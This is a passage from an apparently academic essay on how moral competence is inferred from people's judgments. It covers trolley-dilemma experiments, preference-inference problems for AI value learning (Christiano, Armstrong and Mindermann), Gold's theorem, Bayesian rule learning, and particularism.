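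All the students had also rated ten traditional dilemmas on a five-point scale. In the hypothetical group, each extra point in favour of sacrificing one to save more roughly doubled the odds of choosing to press the button (an odds ratio of 2.14). In the real group, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not significantly different from 1. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas are of little use for predicting behaviour. However, students who favoured sacrifice in the traditional dilemmas felt less doubt and discomfort about their real decision.

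Plunkett and Greene (2019) agreed that hypothetical judgments can't replace the study of real decisions, but disputed the interpretation of the study's results. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that the experiment measured what students chose to do, not what they judged to be right. This matters for moral grammar because a person can do something while believing it is wrong. The students were also, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come, so the "real" choice was partly hypothetical to them.

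Bostyn and Roets (2019) calculated in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, that the real experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. But the statistics in the original article imply a 95% confidence interval for the real group of roughly 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes the hypothetical group's estimate of 2.14, so the association may have been equally strong in both groups.

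Later experiments did find a link between hypothetical judgments and real behavior. For *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and a new team put 794 people in front of three volunteers with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the volunteers would receive a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to the third, and this time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his own account of the study, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

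Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of pain. He traced 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas online four to five years earlier, and gave them dilemmas in which a trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses. Those who had chosen to save the most lives in the earlier study were more likely to save the most bonuses. This link across several years suggests that hypothetical dilemmas do measure something lasting about people, if only roughly.

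Before calling a judgment a mistake, a researcher has to be confident that the description of the case includes everything the person was responding to. In the shock experiment, each participant chose twice, the second time after watching the volunteers suffer the consequences of the first choice. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more equally. A researcher who recorded only "one person or two" would see two different answers to the same dilemma and might attribute the difference to noise. For the participants, the dilemma had changed because some of the volunteers had already suffered. Others gave reasons that no standard trolley model includes, such as that the two people sitting together at least had each other.

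### Two accounts of the same refusals

The experiments vary the conditions of judgment to try to isolate competence. However, even unlimited data would not resolve a more basic difficulty. A judgment results from a performance process acting on a person's competence. Researchers observe only the judgment, and many different pairs of competence and process can produce the same judgment.

Suppose that 100 people judge Footbridge and 89 of them refuse to push the man. Here are two accounts of what happened.

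| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A rule against using people as a means | A rule to save the most lives |
| Performance | Random slips reverse the verdict 11% of the time | A strong aversion to pushing overrides the rule 89% of the time |
| Expected refusals | 89 | 89 |
| Verdict without error | Never push | Always push |

Any set of answers to Footbridge is as probable under one account as under the other, so asking more people about that case wouldn't help us choose between them. Adding Switch seems to favour account A. If 89% of people permit the act in Switch, account A explains both cases with one error rate, whereas account B needs one rate for slips and another for the aversion. But account A then predicts that only 11% of people will permit Ned's act in Loop-means, and in the web study 56% did. Its supporters would have to add a second source of error, such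 as confusion about the loop, and account A would no longer have the advantage of needing only one error rate.

Experiments could show that people have an aversion to pushing that is separate from the process that counts lives. The studies of frontal patients and the foreign-language studies are evidence of this kind. But such evidence wouldn't show that the aversion is an error. A supporter of account A can accept that the aversion exists and say that it is how people apply the rule against using others.

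Both accounts predict the same judgments about Footbridge. But an AI system built on account A would never push the man, while one built on account B always would, so the choice between them matters to anyone who wants a system to act on people's values without copying their mistakes.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this the centre of his argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an engineer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The engineer must work out, even approximately, what the person wants. Christiano calls this problem "easy" because it removes every practical obstacle, such as a shortage of data, but he thinks it is still wide open.

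Christiano argues that engineers can't identify a person's mistakes with the usual machine learning method of preferring the more accurate model. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces everything the person does, including the mistakes. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and comparing models for accuracy doesn't show which parts those are. He writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought", because it determines everything the system will do differently from a human.

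Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains. If a driver is trying to reach a destination, it is reasonable to treat wobbles in the steering as noise. He doubts that such models will work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions result from a messy set of interacting processes, and evolution most likely designed the brain for reproduction, which nobody wants an AI system to maximise on their behalf.

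### Why simplicity does not choose the right account

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that choosing the simplest theory is not enough to identify an irrational agent's preferences.

They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The person's complete behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R). The learner knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R. Without further assumptions, it can't rule out any values, because for every R there is some planner that turns it into π. One such planner ignores R and always produces π.

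This kind of ignorance could lead to bad results. A learner's regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved, judged by the person's true values, and the result it does achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the learner does, its regret would be at least half of the maximum possible under some set of values compatible with the person's behaviour.

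They then ask whether a preference for simplicity would help. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any account of a person must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, since one can just run the planner on the values. No account can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd accounts come very close to this minimum, because each consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code:

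- The person values nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do in every situation, and always succeeds.
- The person objects to doing exactly what they do in every situation, and always does it anyway.

A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to record how large each bias is. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to record the size of the effect for each good and separate it from what people valued.

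Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported partly by philosophers' and economists' long and unsuccessful search for a simple account of human rationality. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible account could be a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

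But another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both parts of the correct account of a person, the new account says that the person wants the opposite of what they really want and has a planner that reliably achieves the opposite of what it aims at. For example, someone who wants to prevent suffering and does so would be described as wanting suffering and preventing it by mistake. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour. The reversed account is also almost exactly as simple as the correct one, since reversing the signs takes only a few more lines of code. So even if the correct account were the simplest, a learner guided by simplicity would have no good reason to prefer it to the reversed one.

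The argument applies to moral judgments as well as to choices, because it needs only unseen principles and an unseen process that turns them into behaviour. The linguistic analogy describes moral competence and performance in this way. It is also logically possible that English speakers know a grammar in which every good sentence is bad, and that they always misreport it. Linguists dismiss this because they assume that speakers mostly get their own language right. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

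### Filters and assumptions

Rawls makes one such assumption in his definition of considered judgments, which excludes answers that people give in distress or for personal gain. This filter works well for self-interest. In a 2012 study by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, people were more willing to hurt others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Few people would conclude that the real choices revealed the participants' moral principles.

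It is harder to decide which judgments to filter out in the mouse experiment. The students in the real version felt very uncomfortable (5.3 out of 7 on average), so Rawls's test seems to favour the judgments of the calmer students who only read about the mice. But Bostyn and colleagues suggest that hypothetical answers are distorted too, because people have no experience of such situations and may answer in a way that makes them look good.

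The filter also does not remove order effects, which were just as large among calm philosophers who had time to reflect. Keeping only the judgments of reflective people would have pushed the results in opposite directions in two studies. Dickinson measured reflectiveness with six puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. People who did well on them were less likely to make consistently utilitarian choices in the earlier hypothetical dilemmas, but more likely to do so when real money was at stake.

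Engineers who work on inverse reinforcement learning usually make a more precise assumption, called noisy rationality, that people choose an option with a probability proportional to exp(βV). Here V is the option's value to them, and β measures how reliably they choose well. When 89 people in 100 refuse to push the man, the odds of refusing are 89 to 11, so β times the difference in value between refusing and pushing is ln(89/11), or about 2.1. The data determine only this product, so the same result could come from people who care a great deal but choose unreliably, or from people who care less but choose more reliably.

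Noisy rationality rules out one of the two accounts of Footbridge. It implies that the more common answer always has the higher value, so account B, on which most people get the case wrong, can't be true. If β is positive, it also rules out the reversed account. But it does this by assuming that people don't make systematic mistakes, and that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions. Applied to the philosophers' choices in the wording experiment, it implies that the gamble is better than the certain option when the outcomes are described as deaths and worse when they are described as rescues.

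An engineer can instead build a particular bias into the learner's model of people. Suppose a woman buys a doughnut whenever she passes a certain shop, but often takes a longer route home to avoid it. A learner that accounts for impatience can infer that she would rather not eat doughnuts, while one that assumes noisy rationality can't easily explain her behaviour. This works only if the engineer chooses the right bias, and even then it may not be enough. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) studied agents who are impatient in the way people seem to be, and showed that even a learner that is given the exact form of the impatience generally can't infer enough about the agents' values to work out which course of action would be best for them.

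The remaining technical option is to learn the biases from data. Filan (2020) introduces an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah by noting that people don't pursue their goals optimally, and that nobody knows exactly how they fall short. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the goals and the shortcomings together. One of their methods started with a planner close to noisy rationality and let it adapt to the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. In their 2019 results, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the approximations that made the learning possible reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. The theorem also still applies, because the method avoids the absurd accounts by starting near rationality, which is an assumption about people that didn't come from the data.

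### Asking people about their own mistakes

Another option is to let people say which of their judgments are mistakes. Some people do this without prompting, like the respondents in the study by Cushman and colleagues who noticed that physical contact had influenced them and rejected it as a reason. A linguist relies on something similar when a listener works through a nested sentence and agrees that it was grammatical after all.

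Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that such reports can settle the matter, because they are also performances. They cite a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values, and most people are better at seeing biases in others than in themselves.

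There is some evidence that judgments about moral principles are unstable in the same way. At the end of the 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Agreement was 62% or 46%, depending on the order in which the philosophers had read the earlier cases. When they repeated the question in 2015, order made no significant difference among philosophers (59% and 62%), so the effect may be small or depend on the other cases in the survey. But non-philosophers that year were more likely to endorse the principle if they had judged Footbridge (60%) than if they had judged the trap door case (50%). The principle treats those two cases alike, so the extra support probably came from the push in Footbridge, which is irrelevant to the principle.

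These reports are still worth collecting because they are new data, and a person who calls an earlier judgment a mistake has given a reason to doubt it. But a learner needs a further assumption about when to believe such reports, and must allow for the possibility that questioning people changes their judgments. Hauser and colleagues point out that discovering a rule of grammar doesn't change how linguists talk, but they suspect that people who discover their own moral principles will start to judge differently. If so, a person's second answer may be evidence of a new competence rather than a correction of the first answer.

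### Favouring relatives

Whether anyone can define error without a prior moral view depends partly on the kind of error. A preference for relatives, for example, could be part of an evolved mechanism for moral judgment, though Rawls might set it aside as a distortion. If so, the mechanism is working properly when a mother chooses to save her son and let five strangers die. In his commentary on Hauser and colleagues, Mallon adds that a psychologist who tested people only on cases involving strangers would misdescribe the mechanism.

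The linguist's pencil doesn't help decide whether the mother's preference is an error, because she would very likely give the same answer with more time to think. Asked whether love for her son had biased her, she might reply that a parent who felt no such bias would be a bad parent. Prinz, too, includes special obligations to people close to us among the ordinary moral rules that people hold. A strict impartialist would say that her bias is strong enough to survive reflection. Both descriptions fit everything she says and does, so choosing between them requires deciding whether morality permits partiality.

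A study's definitions can include such decisions. Dickinson acknowledges that in the classic dilemma, with five people on one track and one on the other, there are moral arguments both for pulling the lever and for doing nothing. Yet he classifies doing nothing as an "immoral" omission. The label doesn't affect what his participants did, but a learner trained on it would treat every refusal to sacrifice the one person as a mistake.

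A researcher can identify some errors without a moral view of this kind. A person who misread the story has made a mistake on any moral theory. So has a person who prefers the gamble under one wording and the certain option under the other, if they agree that the wording shouldn't matter. At least one of that person's answers is wrong by their own standards, so the researcher can give both less weight. The mother's judgment is different because it is stable, she endorses it, and she understood the case. A researcher who still wants to remove it from the data has to argue that she is wrong about what morality requires.

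## How much can be inferred from a finite set of judgments

Suppose a researcher has removed every mistake from the data, so that each remaining verdict reflects a person's moral competence. The researcher still has verdicts on only some cases and wants to predict others. A small calculation shows why the known verdicts alone aren't enough to do this.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

A case in which someone dies can be described by five yes-or-no features: whether the death is a means to the agent's end, whether the agent touches the victim, whether the victim consents, whether the act saves more people than it kills, and whether the agent had promised to protect the victim. These features give 2⁵ = 32 kinds of case. If a moral code labels each kind permissible or impermissible, there are 2³² possible codes, or about 4.3 billion.

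Suppose the researcher learns the correct verdicts on 20 of the 32 kinds. This eliminates almost all the codes, but 2¹² = 4,096 remain, one for each way of labelling the other 12 kinds. For any one of those 12, half of the remaining codes permit the act and half forbid it, so the 20 verdicts give no reason to expect one answer over the other. Even after 31 verdicts, two codes remain, and they differ on the last kind.

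To predict anything, the learner has to assume that some codes are more likely than others. One strong assumption is that the code forbids exactly the acts that fit a single pattern, in which each feature must be present, must be absent, or doesn't matter. "Forbidden if the death is a means and the victim doesn't consent" is one such code. With five features, there are only 3⁵ = 243 patterns, and a handful of verdicts can single one out. But if the person's real code combines several patterns, the learner will either find that no pattern fits or settle on a false one. A more cautious learner could prefer simple codes to complicated ones without excluding any.

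Either assumption has to come from somewhere other than the verdicts. This is true for children, computer programs and psychologists, so nobody in the innateness debate thinks that children start with no assumptions. The dispute is over whether any of their assumptions are specifically about morality.

### Learning from positive examples

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve with an endless supply of examples. Johnson sets out the argument in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004). A learner receives sentences of a language one at a time, in any order, and guesses the language after each one. Every sentence of the language appears at least once. The learner succeeds, or "identifies the language in the limit", if it guesses correctly after finitely many sentences and never changes its guess after that. It doesn't have to know that it has succeeded.

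Many linguists think that children learn language from positive examples, meaning they hear grammatical sentences but get little information about which strings of words are ungrammatical. Gold proved that for certain infinite families of languages, no learner can identify every language in the family from positive examples alone.

A moral example shows how the proof works. Suppose a community has a rule about how long people may keep a borrowed tool. The limit might be any whole number of days, or there might be no limit. A child sees only permissible loans. A cautious child always guesses that the limit is the longest loan so far. If there is no limit, longer loans keep turning up, and this child never stops revising. A bolder child decides at some point that there is no limit, perhaps after seeing loans of up to nine days. If the limit is actually nine days, every later loan will also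 fit this child's guess, so the child will never discover the mistake.

Cleverer strategies don't help. An opponent trying to fool the child could present one-day loans until the child settled on a limit of one day, then add two-day loans until the child settled on two, and so on. Either the child settles on each new limit in turn and never learns that there is no limit, or at some stage it fails to settle on the limit, and the opponent can continue that stage indefinitely.

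The task is much easier if someone tells the child both which loans are permissible and which are not. The child can then list the possible codes in order ("no limit", one day, two days and so on) and always guess the first one that fits every verdict so far. If the limit is nine days, the child will eventually hear that some longer loan was wrong, which eliminates "no limit", and that a nine-day loan was fine, which eliminates the shorter limits. From then on, the child will always guess nine days. Gold showed that this method works for a very large class of languages, whereas positive examples alone are not enough even for a family that contains every finite language and a single infinite one.

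Moral learners seem to get examples of both permitted and forbidden acts. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) reports, from a review of earlier work, that parents rarely give young children explicit moral instruction, and that when they do, it is typically an injunction such as "no!" or "don't!". Children therefore see some acts labelled wrong and many others pass without comment. Silence is some evidence that an act is permitted, though weaker than an explicit "that's fine", since the adult may not have noticed the act. An argument for innate knowledge that relies on Gold's theorem is thus weaker for morality than for language.

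The argument from Gold's theorem isn't strong for language either. Johnson notes that Gold's learner must succeed on every possible sequence of examples, including bizarre ones no child would meet, and may take as long as it likes. Real children need to succeed only in normal surroundings, but must do so within a few years. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which is correct but doesn't hinder people who make calculators.

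Johnson also points out that if two languages share some sentences, a learner's first thousand examples might all come from the shared part, so no fixed number of examples guarantees that the learner will identify the right language. The same is true of moral codes, even when the learner hears both "permissible" and "impermissible" judgments, because two codes may agree on the first thousand cases and differ on the next.

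### Choosing which cases to ask about

Linguists avoid this problem by choosing their examples. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) studies what a learner gains by asking two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which it fails. With both kinds, a learner can work out any regular language (one that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise) exactly. By Gold's theorem, no learner can do this for all regular languages from positive examples alone.

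With membership queries, a researcher who knows of one impermissible case can identify which of the 243 single-pattern codes is in use from just five answers. The known case leaves 32 codes, because each of the five features either matters or doesn't. The researcher then changes one feature of that case at a time and asks about each altered case. If the verdict changes, the feature matters. Someone who waits for cases to come up in ordinary life may never meet the ones that show which features matter.

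The method of minimal pairs, in which the researcher changes one feature of a case at a time, depends on the assumption that a single pattern is at work. Without that assumption, each new verdict only halves the number of possible codes, whichever case the researcher chooses, and 20 verdicts still leave 4,096. The method can also mislead. A killing may be wrong both because it uses the victim as a means and because it breaks a promise to protect him. If the researcher removes either feature, the other still makes the act impermissible, so neither seems to matter.

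Rare exceptions are also hard to find. If a code forbids just one of the 32 kinds, finding it by membership queries may take 31 questions. With 20 features there would be more than a million kinds to search. An equivalence query would reveal the exception at once, but it is hard to see who could answer one. People whose operative principles are unconscious can't inspect a theory of those principles and report where it goes wrong. The closest substitute is to publish the theory and let critics look for counterexamples, though the theory may still be wrong if they find none. Zimmerman, for example, proposed the case of killing one person to save a great many.

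Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, went on to study other kinds of question, including subset queries. In a moral subset query, the researcher would ask whether everything a proposed rule forbids is wrong, and request a counterexample if not. People can sometimes answer such questions. For example, most could probably think of a case where breaking a promise isn't wrong. But failing to think of a counterexample would be poor evidence that none exists, since it depends on what happens to come to mind.

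### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Children can't run experiments of this kind, and nativists argue that the evidence children do get is too thin. Prinz sets out the form of the argument in *Is Morality Innate?* before criticising it. On this argument, children of a certain age know some rule, but a general-purpose learner could not have selected that rule from its many rivals using the evidence they have met. Something specific to the domain must therefore have limited the options in advance.

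Susan Dwyer applied the argument in 1999 to the distinction between moral rules and conventions. Wearing pyjamas to school is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting another child is still wrong. Children begin to treat the two sorts of rule differently between the ages of two and three. But parents don't explain the distinction. They punish breaches of both sorts of rule, and their parenting styles vary widely. Gilbert Harman's example was the principle of double effect. Most parents have never heard of it and hardly any teach it, so if people's judgments follow it, perhaps it is built in.

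Mikhail thinks critics underestimate what children learn. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), he replies to the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who he says treats moral knowledge as a list of simple commands such as "share your toys". Mikhail argues that even young children's moral competence resembles a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency, and that explicit instruction can't account for it.

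Prinz disputes Dwyer's claim that the evidence is thin. He cites research in which parents tended to enforce moral rules by asserting their power and appealing to rights, but enforced conventions by reasoning and appealing to social order. Researchers have observed this in parents of three-year-olds, and there is similar evidence from Japan and India. At a party with four toddlers, Prinz noticed that parents scolded a child who had hurt another and demanded an apology, but never got angry about etiquette. Other children also teach the distinction, since a child who wears pyjamas to school risks ridicule, while one who starts fights makes enemies.

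Dwyer could respond that children also condemn acts that nobody has scolded them for, such as axe murder. Prinz thinks this is easy to explain, because adults tell children not to harm others, and that instruction covers murder with an axe. He predicts that where no such general instruction exists, as with rules about sex or social rank, children will be bad at guessing what adults think. He knows of no moral inference that children make correctly despite too little instruction.

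The ideal test would be a child who had received no moral training. The closest case Prinz finds is Victor, a boy of about twelve who emerged from a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. Once, after Victor had worked well for two hours, his tutor, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, scattered his books instead of rewarding him and dragged him towards a closet he had used for punishment. Victor usually accepted punishment, but this time he fought back and bit Itard, who was delighted and took this as evidence of a sense of justice. But Itard had long been punishing Victor for stealing. Victor may also have been reacting to the loss of an expected reward, as rats do.

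In *Moral nativism* (2010), the philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees with nativists that children reliably develop the capacity to think about norms, and that it is probably an adaptation. He thinks it develops reliably because adults organise the environment in which children learn. He concludes that no persuasive version of the poverty argument applies to morality.

These replies deal well with Dwyer's example, because parents do seem to supply the relevant evidence, but less well with Harman's. Parents often ask "Did you do that on purpose?", but this separates intended harm from accidents, not harm as a means from harm that the child foresaw as a side effect. Probably few parents adjust a punishment to that second distinction. But there may be less to explain than Harman supposed. A poverty argument can be no stronger than the evidence that people know the rule in question, and most people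 in the web study permitted Ned's act, which double effect forbids.

### The size principle

Prinz and Sterelny argue that children have enough evidence, but don't specify how a child gets from the evidence to a rule. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), in which a learner revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence.

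Suppose a child sees adults object to five acts and considers two rules that both fit. A narrow rule forbids 10 kinds of act, and a broad rule forbids those 10 and another 10. If each example is a random draw from what the rule forbids, each kind has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. For five examples, the probabilities are (1/10)⁵ and (1/20)⁵, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. A child who had no initial preference should now be about 97% confident in the narrow rule. If the broad rule were correct, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all five examples came from the 10 kinds that the narrow rule also forbids. This preference for the narrower of two rules that fit the examples is called the size principle. Psychologists had already used it to explain how children learn that "dog" means dogs and not all animals, without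 being told which things are not dogs.

Nichols and colleagues applied the size principle to the difference between doing and allowing. A rule against littering might be act-based and forbid only dropping rubbish, or it might cover litter that people either cause or allow, and so also forbid leaving rubbish that one could pick up. The act-based rule is narrower, so the size principle favours it if all the violations that children hear about are actions.

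The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) summarises experiments in which participants learned unfamiliar rules from examples of violations and then judged new cases. When every example showed someone acting to cause a certain outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions but not to failures to prevent the outcome. When the examples included failures to prevent it, participants applied the rule to those too. They could therefore learn either type of rule, which counts against the idea that people can only acquire rules that distinguish acts from omissions.

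But participants also settled on an act-based rule after a single example, which the size principle can't easily explain. If the broad rule is twice the size of the narrow one, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn a bias towards act-based rules, though they also consider the possibility that it may be innate. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic illustration of this sort of learning in 1955. Someone who has opened many bags of marbles and found only one colour in each can infer the colour of all the marbles in a new bag from just one of them. Similarly, someone who has found that most rules are act-based will expect the next one to be act-based.

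*Unspoken Rules* (2018) offers a similar explanation of Mikhail's residual permission principle, that anything not forbidden is allowed. Participants who had learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those who had learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. This makes sense if they assumed that the teacher was being helpful, since it would be odd to list a few prohibitions if most acts were forbidden. Participants who had learned one rule of each type still tended to assume that a new act was allowed, but less so if it might be harmful. This tendency therefore depends partly on the rules people have learned, although its presence in the mixed case could still have an innate source.

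Nichols's 2021 book *Rational rules* develops these ideas into a general theory of moral learning. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains that the theory also covers double effect. Acts that make a classmate cry on purpose, perhaps to create a diversion, are a subset of acts that foreseeably make a classmate cry, such as setting off a fire alarm. If children hear only about the deliberate ones, they should infer a rule against intended harm. But May notes that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, including unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. A theory of moral learning has to explain how people acquire the broader rules that cover these wrongs as well as the narrow ones.

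The strength of the inference depends on how adults choose what to object to. In the example with two rules, suppose the extra 10 kinds of act are omissions, and adults notice omissions only a tenth as often as actions. About ten in every eleven complaints would then concern actions even under the broad rule, so five complaints about actions would favour the narrow rule by only about 1.6 to 1. A child who assumed that complaints were drawn at random would put the odds at 32 to 1 and be far too confident in the narrow rule.

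A nativist can also object that the theory starts too late. Before learners can use statistics to choose between an act-based rule and an outcome-based one, they must already have concepts such as agent, cause and intention, and must treat these two rules as the serious candidates out of an enormous number. The theory does leave this out, but those concepts are useful well beyond morality, and an innate ability to think about agents and causes is much less than an innate principle of double effect. The experiments are also limited because most of the participants were adults who already knew thousands of rules, so the results show that people can learn this way but not that children do.

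*Learning social rules* raises a different objection. Generalising cautiously from examples is sensible for arbitrary or legal rules, but moral rules are supposed to have a purpose, and someone who considers that purpose may find that a rule should cover more than the examples did. A child who saw only men vote would be right, statistically, to infer that voting was for men. The child would have to think about the purpose of voting to notice that the restriction made no sense. If people revise their principles in this way, a method that learns only from examples of violations will miss part of their moral competence.

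### Rules that apply to some groups

The size principle makes a sharper prediction about parochial norms, which apply only to some groups of people. Some psychologists think people acquire such norms through a tribal bias, automatically assuming that whatever a group does is a rule for that group alone. Partington and colleagues tested the statistical explanation with 480 adults and 120 children.

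Participants saw an island with about 100 cartoon creatures, called Hibbles and Glerks. Roughly a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers from one group, each labelled "against the rule". Participants had to say whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The experimenters varied how much of the population belonged to the group in the video. If the rule applied to everybody, four violators in a row from that group would be a striking coincidence when the group made up only 20% of the population, but unremarkable when it made up 80%.

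The table shows how often adults extended the rule to the other group, next to the prediction for a learner who follows the size principle and begins with no preference.

| Share of population in the group with violators | Adults who extended the rule | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

Adults responded to group size in the predicted direction, which a simple tribal bias can't explain, since the groups were equally distinct in all three conditions. Seven- and eight-year-olds responded in the same direction. They applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor to the island, in 24% of usable trials when the violators' group was a small minority and in 55% when it was a large majority. Five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone about 60% of the time in both conditions.

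Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason statistically but start with a bias towards inclusive rules. The bias is clear, but it can't fully explain the results. A fixed initial preference would raise all three predictions without making people less sensitive to group size, and the adults were much less sensitive than the formula predicts. If we treat the percentages as degrees of belief, the change between the 20% and 80% conditions is about what the formula would predict from less than one example, rather than four. Perhaps participants realised that the experimenter had picked the examples and so did not treat them as random draws. The study is good evidence that people use this kind of information, but weaker evidence that they use it in the way the model describes. Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have also applied Bayesian learning to how a child infers the weight that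 others give to different people's welfare.

### What language models show about innate rules

The success of large language models now challenges the poverty argument in linguistics, where it began. These models write grammatical English and distinguish good sentences from bad ones in most of the minimal pairs linguists have devised, although nobody programmed rules of grammar into them. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that their success refutes Chomsky's approach to language. The models' design and training method do build in assumptions that make some patterns easier to learn than others. But none of these assumptions is a rule of grammar, so it is no longer plausible that grammar is unlearnable in principle without innate grammatical rules.

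The largest models are trained on many thousands of times more words than a child hears, so researchers have also trained smaller models on more realistic amounts, with mixed results. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, and the best models have still done well on grammatical minimal pairs. Also in 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained neural networks on transcripts of speech to children and tested how they formed yes-or-no questions. The networks learned the surface patterns of the speech, but the way they generalised was more consistent with a rule based on word order than with the correct rule, which is based on sentence structure.

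The implications for morality are weaker still. A model trained on ordinary text has been trained on millions of moral verdicts, often with reasons attached, and probably on many discussions of trolley cases. If it distinguishes Ned from Oscar, it may have learned the distinction from philosophical writing, which young children don't read. Text is also more direct evidence about grammar than about morality. Most published sentences are grammatical, so a model can learn grammar from which constructions are common. But novels and newspapers often describe murders, so a model can't infer that an act is permissible from how often it appears. It has to learn from how people comment on acts, and a young child hears far less of such comment.

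May suggests a more informative test, which is to train an AI system under the conditions that children face. If the system learned moral rules, that would support Nichols's theory, and if it didn't, that would count against the theory. The training data would have to record which actions adults object to in front of children and which they don't. The system might still fail because it lacked some general ability, such as understanding other people's intentions, and not because it lacked innate moral rules.

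### Particularism and the need for a pattern

Everyone in this debate assumes that there are principles for the learner to find, but moral particularists deny that any finite set of principles captures morality. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. According to Dancy, people who judge well are sensitive to the details of each case and don't need principles.

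These examples are compatible with there being moral principles. "Return borrowed things to their rightful owner" gives the right answer about the stolen book, and a code for the 32 kinds of case could treat a feature as good in some combinations and bad in others. To rule out a finite set of principles, a particularist has to claim that the exceptions never end, or that nothing unites them.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to this claim in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn to use the word "right" from a finite number of examples, then apply it to new acts, and other people understand them and often agree. Dancy accepts that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, such as in what the agent did or who was hurt. Rightness must therefore depend somehow on these non-moral features. But if these features followed no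 pattern among right acts, the examples would give no guidance about the next case, and nobody could learn the word. Since people do learn it, Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be some pattern.

Counting the possible moral codes supports this argument. We can write any code for the 32 kinds as a string of 32 ones and zeros, which gives about 4.3 billion codes. Fewer than one in a thousand of them can be described by a string at least eleven digits shorter, because there are too few shorter strings. Nearly all possible codes are therefore close to patternless, and a child could do little better than memorise their verdicts one by one. If people can extend a moral practice to new cases, its code must be one of the rare ones with a pattern.

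Some philosophers, following John McDowell, respond that the pattern exists only from a moral point of view. Kind acts, they say, have nothing in common except to someone who already understands the point of calling them kind. But even that person has to recognise a new act as kind from what they see and hear of it, so they must be relying on something in those non-moral facts.

The argument doesn't show that anyone could write the pattern down. A neural network that recognises faces relies on a pattern in the pixels, but nobody can state it as a list of rules. If moral competence is like this, particularists are wrong to deny that there is a pattern but right that no manageable set of principles expresses it. A machine might then learn the pattern from examples, but its designers would have no list of principles they could read to check what it had learned.

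The argument also does not apply where people disagree about new cases. Respondents to the web study largely agreed about Switch, so whatever they had learned from one another seems to cover it, but they were closely divided over Loop-means. Their shared practice may not settle that case, even if each person has a consistent pattern that does.

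## Variation between cultures

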